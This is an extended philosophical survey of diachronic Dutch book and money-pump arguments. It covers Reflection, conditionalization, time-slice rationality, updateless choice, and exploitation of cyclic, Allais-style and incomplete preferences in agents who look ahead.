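In a case from David Christensen (1991), a person can't obey both Reflection and the axioms of probability. As Miller (2022) recounts it in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, a woman thinks there is a small chance that she will come to have credence 0.95 that none of her credences is above 0.90, perhaps because a usually reliable informant tells her that her drink contains a drug with this effect. If it happens, her new belief will be false, because her credence in it will be above 0.90. The axioms therefore require her present credence in it, supposing that she comes to hold it, to be zero, while Reflection requires 0.95.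 Unless she is certain that the drug won't work, she must violate one or the other, and a Dutch book exists for each violation.

W. J. Talbott gives a more ordinary example, in which a woman knows what she had for breakfast today and expects to have forgotten in a year. Suppose her credence that she had eggs is 1 now, and she is sure that it will be 0.1 by then. A bookie can sell her a ticket today for $1 that pays $1 if she had eggs, and buy it back in a year for $0.10. She could prevent the loss by lowering her credence to 0.1 straight after breakfast, but that would be absurd. Everyone forgets breakfasts, so if this loss were proof of irrationality, everyone would be irrational.

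Talbott also noticed that in such cases the agent expects to violate conditionalization. Delia expects to become surer about kebabs without learning anything about them, and the other woman expects to lose a certainty that conditionalization would preserve. These cases worry people who care little about Reflection itself because, as Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection*, the same style of argument supports both rules. If it fails for Reflection, it may fail for conditionalization too.

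Talbott gave up both rules because he thinks people can't be obligated to do what they can't always do. On his view, a sure loss counts against someone only if she is aware of it. Miller objects that rationality surely requires more than avoiding losses you can already see.

### Keeping one Dutch book and dropping the other

Briggs, Mahtani and Rescorla each propose a test that the Dutch book for conditionalization passes and the one for Reflection fails.

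As Mahtani explains Briggs's test, a Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the bets would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different credences and would turn some of them down. Delia's bets don't meet this condition. In a world where she has made all three bets but her credence at ten is still 0.7, she loses £0.04 on the first ticket and cancels the second bet. If kebabs are healthy, she gains £0.10 on the third, so she finishes £0.06 ahead.

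The woman at the races would also profit if she made the morning sale after a dry night and the horse lost. Briggs excludes this case by considering only worlds where what the agent learns is true. The woman makes the morning sale after learning that it rained, so worlds with a dry night are excluded, and she loses money in all the others.

But then whether Delia passes the test depends on whether she will notice how sure she is. If she learns at ten that her credence is 0.9, worlds where it isn't 0.9 don't count either, and she fails the test. Mahtani made this objection in 2012, and Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds it convincing. Delia's attitude early in the evening is just as reasonable whether or not she will later notice her confidence.

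Mahtani's own test is modelled on logical consistency. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is wrong but not inconsistent, because the sentence "all pencils are fish" would be true if "pencil" or "fish" meant something else. If he also believes that some pencil is not a fish, he is inconsistent, because no change in what those words mean would make both sentences true. Mahtani likewise holds that bets show an agent to be incoherent only if they would lose her money whatever their non-logical words meant. The man with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent by this test, because he would lose money whatever "rain" meant.

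Delia doesn't fail this test. The bookie can see her credences at ten, so he knows when to offer the third bet. But the first two bets depend on the sentence "Delia's credence at ten is 0.9", which might be false if "credence" meant something else. The second bet would then be cancelled while the third went ahead, and she could make a profit. Conditionalization's Dutch book avoids this problem because its bets depend on the same sentence that the agent learns.

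Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on sentences that could mean anything. If "credence" meant something else, Delia would be making a different bet, and its result would be irrelevant to the one she made. Mahtani also points out an awkward result of her own test. Someone with credence 0.6 that there are at least two things is deluded but seems coherent. The test counts her as incoherent because the claim contains only logical words, so she would lose a bet on it however the other words in the language were reinterpreted.

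Rescorla's test concerns mistakes about what has happened. The bookie has to know Delia's credence without error to offer her the third bet at the right time. Suppose it is 0.9 but he thinks it isn't, so he doesn't make the offer. If kebabs aren't healthy, she makes £0.16 on the first ticket and £0.70 on the second, a profit of £0.86. He can't rely on her to tell him her credence, because people are sometimes wrong about their own credences. A defence lawyer may convince himself that he doubts his client's guilt when he is really confident of it.

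The woman and the bookie at the races might both be wrong about the rain. Rescorla shows that a small change to the bets solves this problem. In the morning, the bookie always offers to buy the ticket on the horse for $0.50, and they agree to cancel the sale if it didn't rain. The woman then loses $0.05 even if they are both wrong.

No such change can repair the Dutch book argument for Reflection. Rescorla proves that nobody can make a Dutch book of this sturdier kind against an agent who conditionalizes and obeys the axioms, whether or not she obeys Reflection. If such an agent had Delia's credences and became certain that her credence in healthy kebabs was 0.9, conditionalizing would give her a credence of 0.7. She would be wrong about her own credence, but she would turn down the third bet.

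| | What the bets must do to count against the agent | Reflection | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs | Lose in every world where what she learns is true, even if she has other credences there | Fails, unless she learns her own credence | Passes |
| Mahtani | Lose whatever the non-logical words mean | Fails | Passes, if the bookie may know how she would respond to evidence |
| Rescorla | Lose even when she and the bookie are both certain of the same falsehood | Fails | Passes |

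These tests distinguish the two principles, but not reasonable people from unreasonable ones. Mahtani describes a science student, Fred, who will get carried away if his experiment succeeds. His credence in his hypothesis, given success, is 0.7, but it will jump to 0.9 if he sees the experiment succeed. He thinks the experiment has a 0.2 chance of success. His loss of £0.04 counts against him in all three tests.

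Now suppose the bookie bets with Delia on whether she will be drunk at ten, rather than on what her credence will be. If she'll know when she is drunk, her numbers are the same as Fred's, so the bookie can take £0.04 from either of them. This holds even if Fred endorses his reaction while Delia only foresees hers, which would be a good reason to criticize him and excuse her.

Forgetting raises the same difficulty. Mahtani considers a weaker version of conditionalization that applies only when an agent keeps all her old evidence, so the woman who forgets her breakfast would not violate it. Whether a Dutch book supports the weaker rule or the original one depends on whether the bookie may use the fact that she will forget. Mahtani says that what we let the bookie know reflects our intuitions about what matters to coherence. So a philosopher needs a view about forgetting before deciding which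 Dutch books to accept. Mahtani and Rescorla leave open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

### Defending Reflection without a bookie

Another response is to keep Reflection but limit it to changes of belief that the agent has reason to trust. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes van Fraassen's principle to be about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general, which excludes getting drunk and forgetting. The limited principle is sensible, but van Fraassen's Dutch book can't justify the limit, because the bookie profits just as much when the change is for the worse.

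van Fraassen (1995) returned to the problem with an argument that doesn't rely on Dutch books. He was answering critics whose examples mostly resembled Ulysses, who foresees a period when his mind won't work properly. According to Rescorla, he argued that anyone who conditionalizes must also satisfy Reflection. Rescorla cites Jonathan Weisberg's reply that this follows only if the agent is certain that she will conditionalize and that she will know her own credences. Delia isn't certain of the first, which is precisely why she distrusts herself at ten.

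Huttegger, in *In Defense of Reflection* (2013), argues that Dutch books over time have a sound basis if we read them undogmatically. He also derives reflection principles from the aim of having accurate beliefs. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. By Delia's credences early in the evening, a credence of 0.9 at ten has an expected inaccuracy of

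0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.25.

A credence of 0.7 does best, at 0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.21. So if she could choose her credence at ten, she would choose 0.7, and her credences would then satisfy Reflection. This gives her a reason to stay sober, but not a reason to defer to the credence she will have if she gets drunk.

Van Fraassen (2023) replies to Rescorla in *Reflection and conditionalization*, saying that Rescorla uses a weakened concept of sure loss and weakened assumptions about how well agents know their own minds. Rescorla thinks that stronger assumptions would limit Reflection to agents with perfect knowledge of their own credences, which no human has.

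### A couple with a joint account

Christensen drew a more general lesson, using the example of a husband and wife who share a bank account but disagree about the weather. Her credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.6, and his is 0.4. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on rain for $0.60 and buys the same ticket from him for $0.40. Their account loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

Nobody would conclude that the husband or the wife is irrational, or that they form a single irrational agent, just because a bookie can profit from their disagreement. They may have started from different but reasonable assumptions about the weather, and married people don't have to agree.

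A Dutch book over time has the same form. Suppose Delia thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her husband has credence 0.9 in healthy kebabs, and she would stay at 0.7 even if he did. The bookie can offer her the first two bets with her husband's credence in place of her own at ten. If her husband's credence is 0.9, the bookie then makes the third bet with him. Again the couple lose £0.04 between them. The husband has taken the place of Delia at ten, so if their disagreement is harmless, we need some reason other than the loss to object when she disagrees with her later self.

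Other writers have since used the comparison. Bradley (2024) notes in *How to lose your memory without losing your money* that Beddor, following Christensen, compared Dutch books against "shifty" agents, whose beliefs may depend on what is at stake, to Dutch books against forgetful agents.

Miller draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison. If two diners add up the same bill and get different totals, something has gone wrong, just as it has when one diner adds it up twice and gets different totals. He compares such cases to a problem in computer science in which several generals must agree on a plan, but some may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. A system has the same problem if a faulty part gives out conflicting values and nobody can detect or correct the fault. Miller argues that simultaneous Dutch books, Dutch books over time and disagreements between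 equals all come from faults like this. He therefore sees no principled reason to count only simultaneous Dutch books against ideal rationality, though he adds that ideal agents of this sort don't set the standard for human beings.

The restaurant bill example supports Miller because a sum has one right answer and both diners are looking at the same figures. Delia and her later self may be in that position, but two people with different experience of the weather aren't. Even when their disagreement is reasonable, the couple can protect their account by agreeing on a single price for bets on rain. They have to coordinate, but neither has to change their beliefs.

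Christensen's argument also weakens the case for conditionalization, which Christensen accepts. As Miller points out, Dutch books over time are the leading support for that case.

### Options as decisions

Time-slice rationality is the view that the comparison with two people is literally true. Each momentary stage of a person, or time-slice, has its own beliefs and desires, and rationality applies to each stage separately. Hedden defends this view by asking what an agent's options are.

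His concern is what you ought to do given your own view of the world. If you hand a friend with a headache what you justifiably believe are painkillers, you have done what you ought in this sense, even if the pills turn out to be rat poison. This kind of "ought" should be able to guide you, and other people should be able to use it to judge you and to predict what you will do if you are rational. Hedden argues that your options must therefore meet three conditions:

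- You can do them.
- You believe that you can do them and that they are completely under your control.
- They depend only on your present beliefs and desires.

A hiker comes to a swollen creek. She could get across, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she would make it. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for a safer place. A second hiker has exactly the same beliefs and desires but couldn't get across. It would be just as strange to say that one ought to cross and the other ought to go home, when everything looks the same to both.

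So deciding to cross the creek may be an option in Hedden's sense, but crossing it isn't. He concludes that your options at any moment are all and only the decisions you can make at that moment. You can decide now on a whole sequence of actions, but carrying out the sequence isn't an option, because it also depends on what you do later.

He applies this to a professor invited to write a paper. The best outcome is for her to accept and write it, but she believes that if she accepts, she will never write it. Of the decisions open to her, declining has the highest expected value, so she ought to decline. She may still deserve criticism for lacking self-control, or for holding a low opinion of herself on poor evidence, but those faults are separate from her decision, which is right given what she believes.

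Hedden then constructs what he considers the best argument that preferences are irrational if they lead to a foreseeable loss over time. With such preferences, you seem bound to do something you ought not to do. Either you follow them at every step and complete a sequence you ought not to complete, or you depart from them at some step and make a choice you ought not to make. But a rational agent never has to do what it ought not to do, so the preferences must be irrational.

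Hedden replies that there is no sequence you ought not to complete, because a sequence isn't an option. We can only ask whether each decision along the way was rational when the agent made it. The same reply applies to money pumps and to Dutch books over time. Hedden also rejects the Dutch book argument for the axioms of probability, whose bets are simultaneous, but for a different reason. He thinks someone can have credences that violate the axioms without being willing to accept all the bets.

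### A prisoner's dilemma between selves

One of Hedden's examples comes from Parfit. A Russian nobleman is 20 and fervently left-wing, but he knows that by middle age he will be just as fervently right-wing. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now giving $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes.

| | Gives to the right at 60 | Gives nothing at 60 |
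|---|---|---|
| **Signs for the left at 20** | The gifts cancel out, and he has spent $100,000 | The left gains $50,000 |
| **Doesn't sign at 20** | The right gains $50,000 | He keeps $100,000 |

At 20 he prefers to sign whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right whatever he did at 20. So he does both and wastes the money, although at both ages he prefers making neither gift to making both.

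This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two prisoners are the same man at different ages. Most theorists don't consider two separate prisoners who both defect irrational as a pair, and Hedden takes the same view of the nobleman at 20 and at 60.

The comparison assumes that the young man can't control what he will do at 60. If he believed he could, and signed the contract without also deciding to give nothing later, he would have made a poor decision at 20. But if he thought he had no control, or wrongly thought he had it, every decision he makes can be rational even though the money is wasted.

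A defender of dynamic consistency could excuse the nobleman because his desires change, but has a less obvious reply to a case from Dougherty. A patient will have either four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or no surgery on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. A coin toss has already settled which, but she doesn't know how it landed. A drug will make her forget on Wednesday whether she had surgery on Tuesday. She cares about future pain rather than past pain, and she dislikes risk.

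On Monday someone offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes if she is on the first course and lengthen it by 31 if she is on the second. The pill brings the two possible amounts of future pain closer together and adds only one minute on average, so she takes it. By Wednesday only Thursday's pain remains, and there is less of it on the first course than on the second. To even them out again, she takes another pill, which adds 30 minutes on the first course and removes 30 on the second. Together, the pills guarantee her one extra minute of pain. Many people are glad to have pain behind them, and it isn't clear that they are wrong to feel this way just because it can lead to an extra minute of pain.

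In one of Hedden's examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to a woman one at a time. She goes to hell if she eats infinitely many and to heaven otherwise, and she would also like to eat as much apple as she can. No single slice changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she has a reason to eat each one, and she ends up in hell. Philosophers have mostly been reluctant to call her preferences irrational, and Hedden takes this as a reason to be cautious about inferring irrationality from losses in other cases.

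### Earlier plans and updateless choice

DiGiovanni uses this view to argue against dynamic consistency and updateless decision theory. An agent at time 0 and the same agent at time 1 may share nearly all their values, but they have different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view. He thinks each should do what it judges best and treat the other as someone it may need to coordinate with. On this view, the later agent has no duty to prevent a loss that results from both their decisions, because it makes only one of them.

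His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. You can see $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other, and the predictor put the million there because it expected you to leave the $1,000. Before you saw the boxes, you would have wanted to be someone who leaves the $1,000. Now that you see them, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the million.

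Time-slice rationality can explain why your earlier self should have bound you to take only the million, if it could. But DiGiovanni denies that merely intending to take one box binds you to do it. The intention doesn't oblige your later self either, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. Everyday intentions rarely raise this problem because usually nothing relevant changes before you act on them. And when you promise to keep a secret, your conscience will make you less willing to tell it later.

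An updateless agent can reply that it is choosing a policy, and that the policy of taking one box makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only from the point of view of someone who is still uncertain what the boxes contain. You already know what they contain, so judging your choice from that point of view assumes the conclusion.

DiGiovanni treats Parfit's hitchhiker in the same way. Joe Carlsmith asks why the hitchhiker, who would happily arrange for a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay, shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni imagines that the man's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Burning it would achieve nothing because her son is already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the man has no more reason to pay than she has to burn the money.

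This also weakens the case for reflective consistency. A time-slice theorist can allow us to ask whether an agent endorses its own way of deciding, because the agent can consider that at a single moment. But if my later self is like another person, my wish to control what it does does not count against how it decides, any more than my wish to control my neighbour counts against him.

DiGiovanni grants that an earlier self might reasonably convince itself that updateless choice is rational, because of the good effects of believing it. He gives three reasons not to extend this too far:

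- Some people use updateless reasoning to settle what to believe about their own existence, when no earlier self was around to want a commitment.
- Others apply it to facts of logic, as if they had once existed without knowing those facts.
- People may mistake intentions for commitments, and so give things up without getting the benefits that a real commitment would bring.

Time-slice rationality doesn't by itself settle how to choose in the original Newcomb problem. A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggests that a time-slice agent could still take one box there because its choice and the prediction depend on the same reasoning. Time-slice rationality does rule out using an earlier state of uncertainty to judge a choice made after the uncertainty has gone.

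### Reversing every hour

Suppose a man prefers an opera ticket to a theatre ticket at one o'clock, the theatre ticket at two, the opera ticket again at three, and so on. Nothing he learns explains the changes. Each hour he pays $1 to swap the ticket he has for the one he wants, and after 24 swaps he has the ticket he started with and $24 less. His preferences are coherent at every moment, and every swap gets him what he wants at the time. If rationality applies only to a person's preferences at a single moment, it is hard to see how we can call him irrational, since his one o'clock self and his two o'clock self want different things, as two people might.

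Hedden denies that his view permits everything. He thinks we should look for ways to criticize preferences on grounds other than the losses they lead to. Cyclic preferences are an example. You have reason to prefer A to B only if there is more reason to want A than B. If there is more reason to want A than B, and more reason to want B than C, there can't be more reason to want C than A. So someone with cyclic preferences must have at least one preference that no reasons support, and we can tell this from her preferences at a single moment. But that argument doesn't apply to the man with the tickets, who never has cyclic preferences at any one time. Hedden says we would need some other independent argument to show that changes of preference are irrational.

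Changes of belief are easier to criticize. Suppose the man's credence in rain jumped between 0.9 and 0.1 every hour while his evidence stayed the same. If that evidence supports only one credence, at most one of his two credences fits it, and a time-slice theorist could say that he is irrational during at least half the hours of the day. But if the evidence allows a range of credences, the theorist can't criticize him for moving within that range, however often he does so.

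We might also criticize him for failing to control himself. Hedden mentions the suggestion that foreseeable losses show that a rational agent must be able to bind its later selves and know that it can. If the man has that ability and knows it, he ought to decide to swap once and then keep the ticket, so Hedden can fault him for not deciding this. If he lacks it, we can perhaps call his lack of control a failure of rationality, but not the swaps themselves. Given that he can't control what he will want or do an hour from now, each payment is the best decision open to him, and he can go on making them all his life without ever choosing irrationally.

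## Whether an agent who looks ahead can still be exploited

The man with the tickets loses money because his preferences keep changing, but the cyclic trader always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can therefore work out in advance what she'll do at every step. If doing so is enough to keep her from losing money, a money pump shows only that she was short-sighted.

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" may well reject the next offer and so stop the money pump.

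### One swap and no more

Suppose a dealer will offer the trader the usual three swaps (A for C, C for B, B for A) at $1 each, and will go home as soon as she refuses one. The fees are too small to reverse any of her preferences. A sophisticated chooser starts from the last offer:

- *Third offer.* She would be holding B and have paid $2. She prefers A, so she would pay the third dollar.
- *Second offer.* She would be holding C and have paid $1. Taking B would lead to the third swap, and so to A for $3 in all. She likes C for $1 better than that, so she would refuse.
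- *First offer.* Since she would refuse the second offer, accepting this one gets her C for $1. She prefers that to A, so she accepts.

A sophisticated chooser makes one swap, stops, and has something she prefers to what she started with. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that longer cycles and extra rounds make no difference. As long as a refusal ends the offers, she makes her first swap only if she prefers the eventual outcome to what she already has.

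### A dealer who comes back

Rabinowicz had thought that foresight protected an agent from the money pump, but in 1997 he found a version that works on agents who look ahead. In this version, the dealer makes only three visits and repeats any offer the agent refuses.

```
Visit 1
├─ accept → Visit 2
│           ├─ accept → Visit 3:  accept → A, $3 paid
│           │                     refuse → B, $2 paid
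│           └─ refuse → Visit 3:  accept → B, $2 paid
│                                 refuse → C, $1 paid
└─ refuse → Visit 2
            ├─ accept → Visit 3:  accept → B, $2 paid
            │                     refuse → C, $1 paid
            └─ refuse → Visit 3:  accept → C, $1 paid
                                  refuse → A, nothing paid
```

On the third visit she accepts whatever she has done before, because one more swap always gets her something she prefers. On the second visit she knows she will accept on the third, so refusing now would leave her one swap further back in the cycle at the end. She would rather be one swap further on, so she accepts. On the first visit, she therefore expects to end up with A and $3 poorer if she accepts, or with B and $2 poorer if she refuses. She prefers the first outcome, so she accepts and ends up paying $3 to have A, which she already owned.

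The first dealer couldn't exploit her because refusing his second offer let her keep C. This time she foresees that a single refusal won't let her keep anything. She sees that three refusals would leave her with A and all her money, but also that she wouldn't make all three. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of visits, provided the fees never reverse her preferences.

### What she has to believe about herself

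This reasoning assumes that she would choose rationally, and expect to go on doing so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson describes predictions that would save her without that assumption. Suppose she expects that if she accepts the first offer, she will refuse the next two and end up with C for $1. If she refuses the first offer, she expects to accept the next two and end up with B for $2. She prefers B for $2, so she refuses the first offer, and the dealer never sells her own A back to her. The two refusals she predicts would be irrational, but they would come only after she had made the mistake of accepting the first offer, and it isn't clear why she must expect to choose rationally after that.

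Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a pump that avoids this problem. The dealer makes up to three offers, and he leaves as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay him $1 to go away, and keep A.
2. She can swap A for B, free of charge.
3. She can swap A for C, free of charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she prefers C to A, so she would accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer would therefore be between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between A for $1 and B, so she pays the dollar.

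Here she needs to trust herself only at points she can reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose she could reach the third offer that way. She would take C, and she would have known this when she turned down B, which she prefers to C. Turning down B would then have been irrational, so she can't reach the third offer without an irrational choice. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without one. She would take B, since refusing it is irrational. But she prefers paying $1 for A to getting B, so refusing to pay the dollar would have been irrational too. Her only rational choice is therefore to pay at the start.

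The dealer can put further offers in front of these and extract more than $1 million from her, if adding a penny to both sides of a comparison never changes her preference. Gustafsson thinks that the amount doesn't matter. What he needs are these premises:

- The series of offers is possible. She knows all of it in advance, and her preferences stay the same throughout.
- If she prefers one thing to another, there is some fee, however small, that she would pay to get it.
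- Her choice at each point should depend only on what can still happen (separability).
- At any point that she can reach without an irrational choice, she chooses rationally and trusts herself to do so at other such points.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If someone's preferences would force her to do something irrational in *some* possible situation, the preferences are irrational, even if she is never in that situation.

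### Disputes about what the pump proves

A time-slice theorist like Hedden would say that the trader couldn't have kept A for free. To keep it, she needed her later selves to refuse two swaps, and she knew they wouldn't. Gustafsson agrees that paying is the right choice given her preferences, but he blames the preferences because they are why she can't rely on herself. He also rejects Hedden's comparison with two prisoners who both defect. The prisoners are in trouble because they want different things, whereas the trader wants the same things throughout and always knows what she has already done. This is a good reply to the comparison, since the trader's desires don't change as the Russian nobleman's do. But a theorist who never counts a foreseeable loss as evidence of irrationality can still reject the premise that paying for what you could have kept for free shows irrationality.

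Rabinowicz accepts that his pump works but denies that it shows the preferences to be irrational, because people can have good grounds for cyclic preferences. He cites George Schumm's example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The second box has a nicer blue than the first, the third has a nicer green than the second, and the first has a nicer red than the third. In each comparison, the other two colours look the same to her because she can't distinguish close shades. She follows the sensible rule of preferring the box that looks better in one colour and no worse in the others, so she prefers the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Rabinowicz thinks we have to weigh such grounds alongside the risk of exploitation.

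Arif Ahmed proposes a different defence, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation. The trader should avoid, if she can, any option that might lead to a result she wouldn't have chosen from all the plans open to her. She wouldn't have chosen to get A for $1 when she could have it for nothing, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the argument for paying still applies to her, and he also gives a pump that works despite self-regulation. She starts with a ticket that has an equal chance of winning A, B or C. She can pay $1 now to receive no further offers. If she doesn't, then after the draw the dealer will offer her, for $2, the thing she prefers to whatever she has won: C if she has A, A if she has B, or B if she has C. She would accept in every case. Refusing to pay the $1 therefore leaves her with the same equal chances at A, B and C, but $2 poorer instead of $1. She wouldn't have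 chosen either result from the full list of plans, so self-regulation rules out neither, and she pays the $1.

### Seeing the book coming

Levi and Patrick Maher applied Schick's objection to bets. The woman at the races, who planned to have credence 0.5 in her horse after rain instead of 0.6, was certain to lose $0.05 by buying three tickets in the evening and selling her bet back if it rained. On their view, she can foresee this loss and should refuse the evening's tickets, and the bookie will then give up.

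Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, asks why the bookie would go home after the agent refuses the evening bet. If it rains, he can return in the morning and offer her $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins, whether or not she bet the night before. She will think the price fair and sell. But by her evening credences, the ticket is worth $0.60 if it rains, so she expects to lose $0.10 on the sale in that case. Since rain has a 0.5 chance, refusing the evening bet also costs her $0.05 on average.

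Suppose the bookie also adds a cent in her favour to each transaction:

| | Dry | Rain, horse wins | Rain, horse loses | Expected value in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys tonight, sells after rain | −$0.02 | −$0.01 | −$0.01 | −$0.015 |
| Refuses tonight, sells after rain | $0 | −$0.49 | +$0.51 | −$0.045 |
| Refuses both | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She would like to refuse both, but she knows that after rain she will sell. So she chooses between the first two rows and takes the sure loss.

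The bookie's plan to return is credible. If he starts with the same credences as she does and conditionalizes, then after it rains he will value the ticket at $0.60 and be glad to buy it for $0.51.

Skyrms also considers letting the woman choose her updating rule before any betting starts. If she chooses conditionalization, her prices will always match those of a bookie who shares her starting credences and also conditionalizes, so she expects to lose nothing to him, whereas she expects to lose if she chooses a different rule. Her choice is close to a test of reflective consistency, because she is judging a way of updating rather than a bet, and conditionalization passes. But nobody in this game pays her for what she would have done had things turned out differently, so the result doesn't show that conditionalization also passes in counterfactual mugging.

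Skyrms agrees with Levi and Maher that rationality doesn't require coherence at all costs. Ulysses shouldn't make himself certain that he would be safe listening to the sirens just so that his later belief will fit the rule.

Rabinowicz repairs the Dutch book against the woman who expects a manipulative speech in the same way. If the speech works, she will sell for $10 a ticket that she now thinks would be worth $15. Nothing she does today will prevent that, so a small bonus on each of today's bets is enough to make her take them. Looking ahead doesn't protect her from exploitation. Rabinowicz still thinks she may be rational, and he suggests that the same could be true of the cyclic trader, though he acknowledges that the trader, unlike the woman, doesn't expect her own judgement to get worse.

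### A dollar for the Allais chooser

The Allais chooser violates Independence. Before the draw, she plans to gamble for $5 million if the ball is white, but after a white ball is drawn she prefers $1 million for sure. She could be charged for changing her mind only because she was myopic, meaning that she chose without considering what she would prefer later.

Gustafsson describes a money pump that works on her even when she looks ahead. Suppose she already has a ticket that lets her play the gamble if the ball is white. Before the draw, a dealer tells her that if the ball is white, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket, unless she pays him $1 now not to.

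| | Orange | White |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | nothing | plays the gamble |
| Pays the dealer to leave | loses $1 | plays the gamble, $1 poorer |
| Doesn't pay, then takes the million | nothing | $1 million |

She foresees that she would take the million, so not paying gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Paying gives her a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, less a dollar. She prefers the latter and pays, although she could have had the same gamble without the fee by refusing both offers. A myopic chooser would have kept her dollar because, without thinking about the second offer, she would have seen no reason to pay. In effect, the dealer sells the sophisticated chooser protection from her own later choice. She also fails the reflective test, since she would gladly have accepted that protection for free.

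This pump covers people who prefer one prospect to another but reverse that preference when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Expected utility theory also rules out preferring one prospect to another but being indifferent between the mixtures. To cover that case, Gustafsson needs further premises, including Completeness (that any two options are comparable) and transitivity.

Gustafsson has no true money pump for Continuity, the last axiom. Someone might prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. A dealer can charge this person a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. Gustafsson calls this arbitrarily close to exploitation, but the person does get a lower risk of death for the fee. So even if all his other arguments work, arguments from foreseeable sure losses don't establish the whole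 of expected utility theory.

### Never choosing worse than what you turned down

Someone can fail to rank two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has a choice between a teaching job and a nursing job, and can't say which she prefers. If she were indifferent, adding $100 a year to either salary would make her prefer that job. It doesn't, even though she prefers each job with the extra $100 to the same job without it. She neither prefers one job to the other nor is indifferent between them, so her preferences violate Completeness.

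An agent might swap a teaching offer for a nursing offer, then swap that for the teaching job at $100 less pay. She never accepts an offer she likes less than the one she gives up, yet she ends up with a worse version of the job she started with. However, she doesn't have to make the second swap, and if she stops after the first, she has only exchanged one job for another.

Gustafsson's pump is meant to close this gap in the argument. The woman holds the teaching offer, and a recruiter makes her up to four further offers, stopping when she accepts one:

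1. Teaching at $100 less.
2. Teaching at $200 less.
3. Nursing at full pay.
4. Nursing at $100 less.

If she refuses all four offers, she teaches at full pay. But she might accept the fourth, nursing at $100 less, since she doesn't prefer teaching to it. Refusing the third offer, nursing at full pay, would therefore risk leaving her with the same job at $100 less, with no chance of anything she prefers to nursing at full pay. So she would accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between teaching at $200 less and nursing at full pay, and might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, teaching at $100 less, she therefore risks losing $200 instead of $100, with no chance of anything she prefers to that offer. So she accepts it and teaches at $100 less, though she could have taught at full pay.

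She can escape by adopting a policy of never choosing something worse than an option she has turned down. If she turns down teaching at $100 less, she won't then accept it at $200 less. If she turns down nursing at full pay, she won't accept nursing at lower pay, so she will teach at full pay. She can predict from the start that refusing the first offer will lead either to nursing at full pay, which is no worse than teaching at $100 less, or to teaching at full pay, which is better. She no longer has a reason to take a pay cut, so she ends up with one of the two jobs at full pay.

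If her preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against one of them. Suppose it forbids Y because she turned down X, which she prefers to Y, but permits Z. If she preferred Y to Z, she would also prefer X to Z, and the policy would forbid Z too. So she doesn't prefer Y to Z, and taking Z instead of Y doesn't go against her preferences. But the policy can make the cyclic trader act against hers. If she turned down B, which she prefers to C, the policy would forbid C, and she would have to keep A even though she prefers C to A.

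Under the policy, what the woman should choose depends on her history as well as on her preferences and options. Suppose two women with the same preferences each have to choose between nursing and teaching at $100 less. One gave up a full-pay teaching offer to reach this choice, so she has to choose nursing. The other never had that offer and may take either job. The first woman also behaves exactly as if she preferred nursing to the lower-paid teaching job, even though her preferences still don't rank the two jobs.

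Gustafsson discusses a similar proposal, that you stick to a plan as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He grants that this would block his argument if rationality *required* sticking to the plan, but he sees nothing irrational about departing from it. Once the full-pay teaching offer has gone, it is a sunk cost, and the woman still doesn't prefer nursing to the lower-paid teaching job.

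Gustafsson therefore concludes that her mistake is the first swap, from teaching to nursing. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational, and by separability it can't be the second. Whether the first is irrational can't depend on what she actually does afterwards. So she shouldn't make it if she knows the second offer is coming, even if she is certain that she will refuse that offer. He admits that this may seem puzzling, because if she is certain, she expects to be a nurse at full pay, which she doesn't like any less than teaching. Someone who finds his conclusion implausible has a reason to doubt separability, because the other steps are hard to fault.

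### Should branches that can no longer happen matter?

Separability is the claim that two decisions offering the same possible futures call for the same choice. It seems obvious when we consider sunk costs. If you have paid for a bad meal and are no longer hungry, the money is gone whether or not you finish it. The trader can't undo her earlier choices either, so they seem irrelevant to what she should choose now. Hammond needs separability to derive expected utility from dynamic consistency. If it is true, his side can use Gustafsson's pumps against people who look ahead, as well as against the short-sighted.

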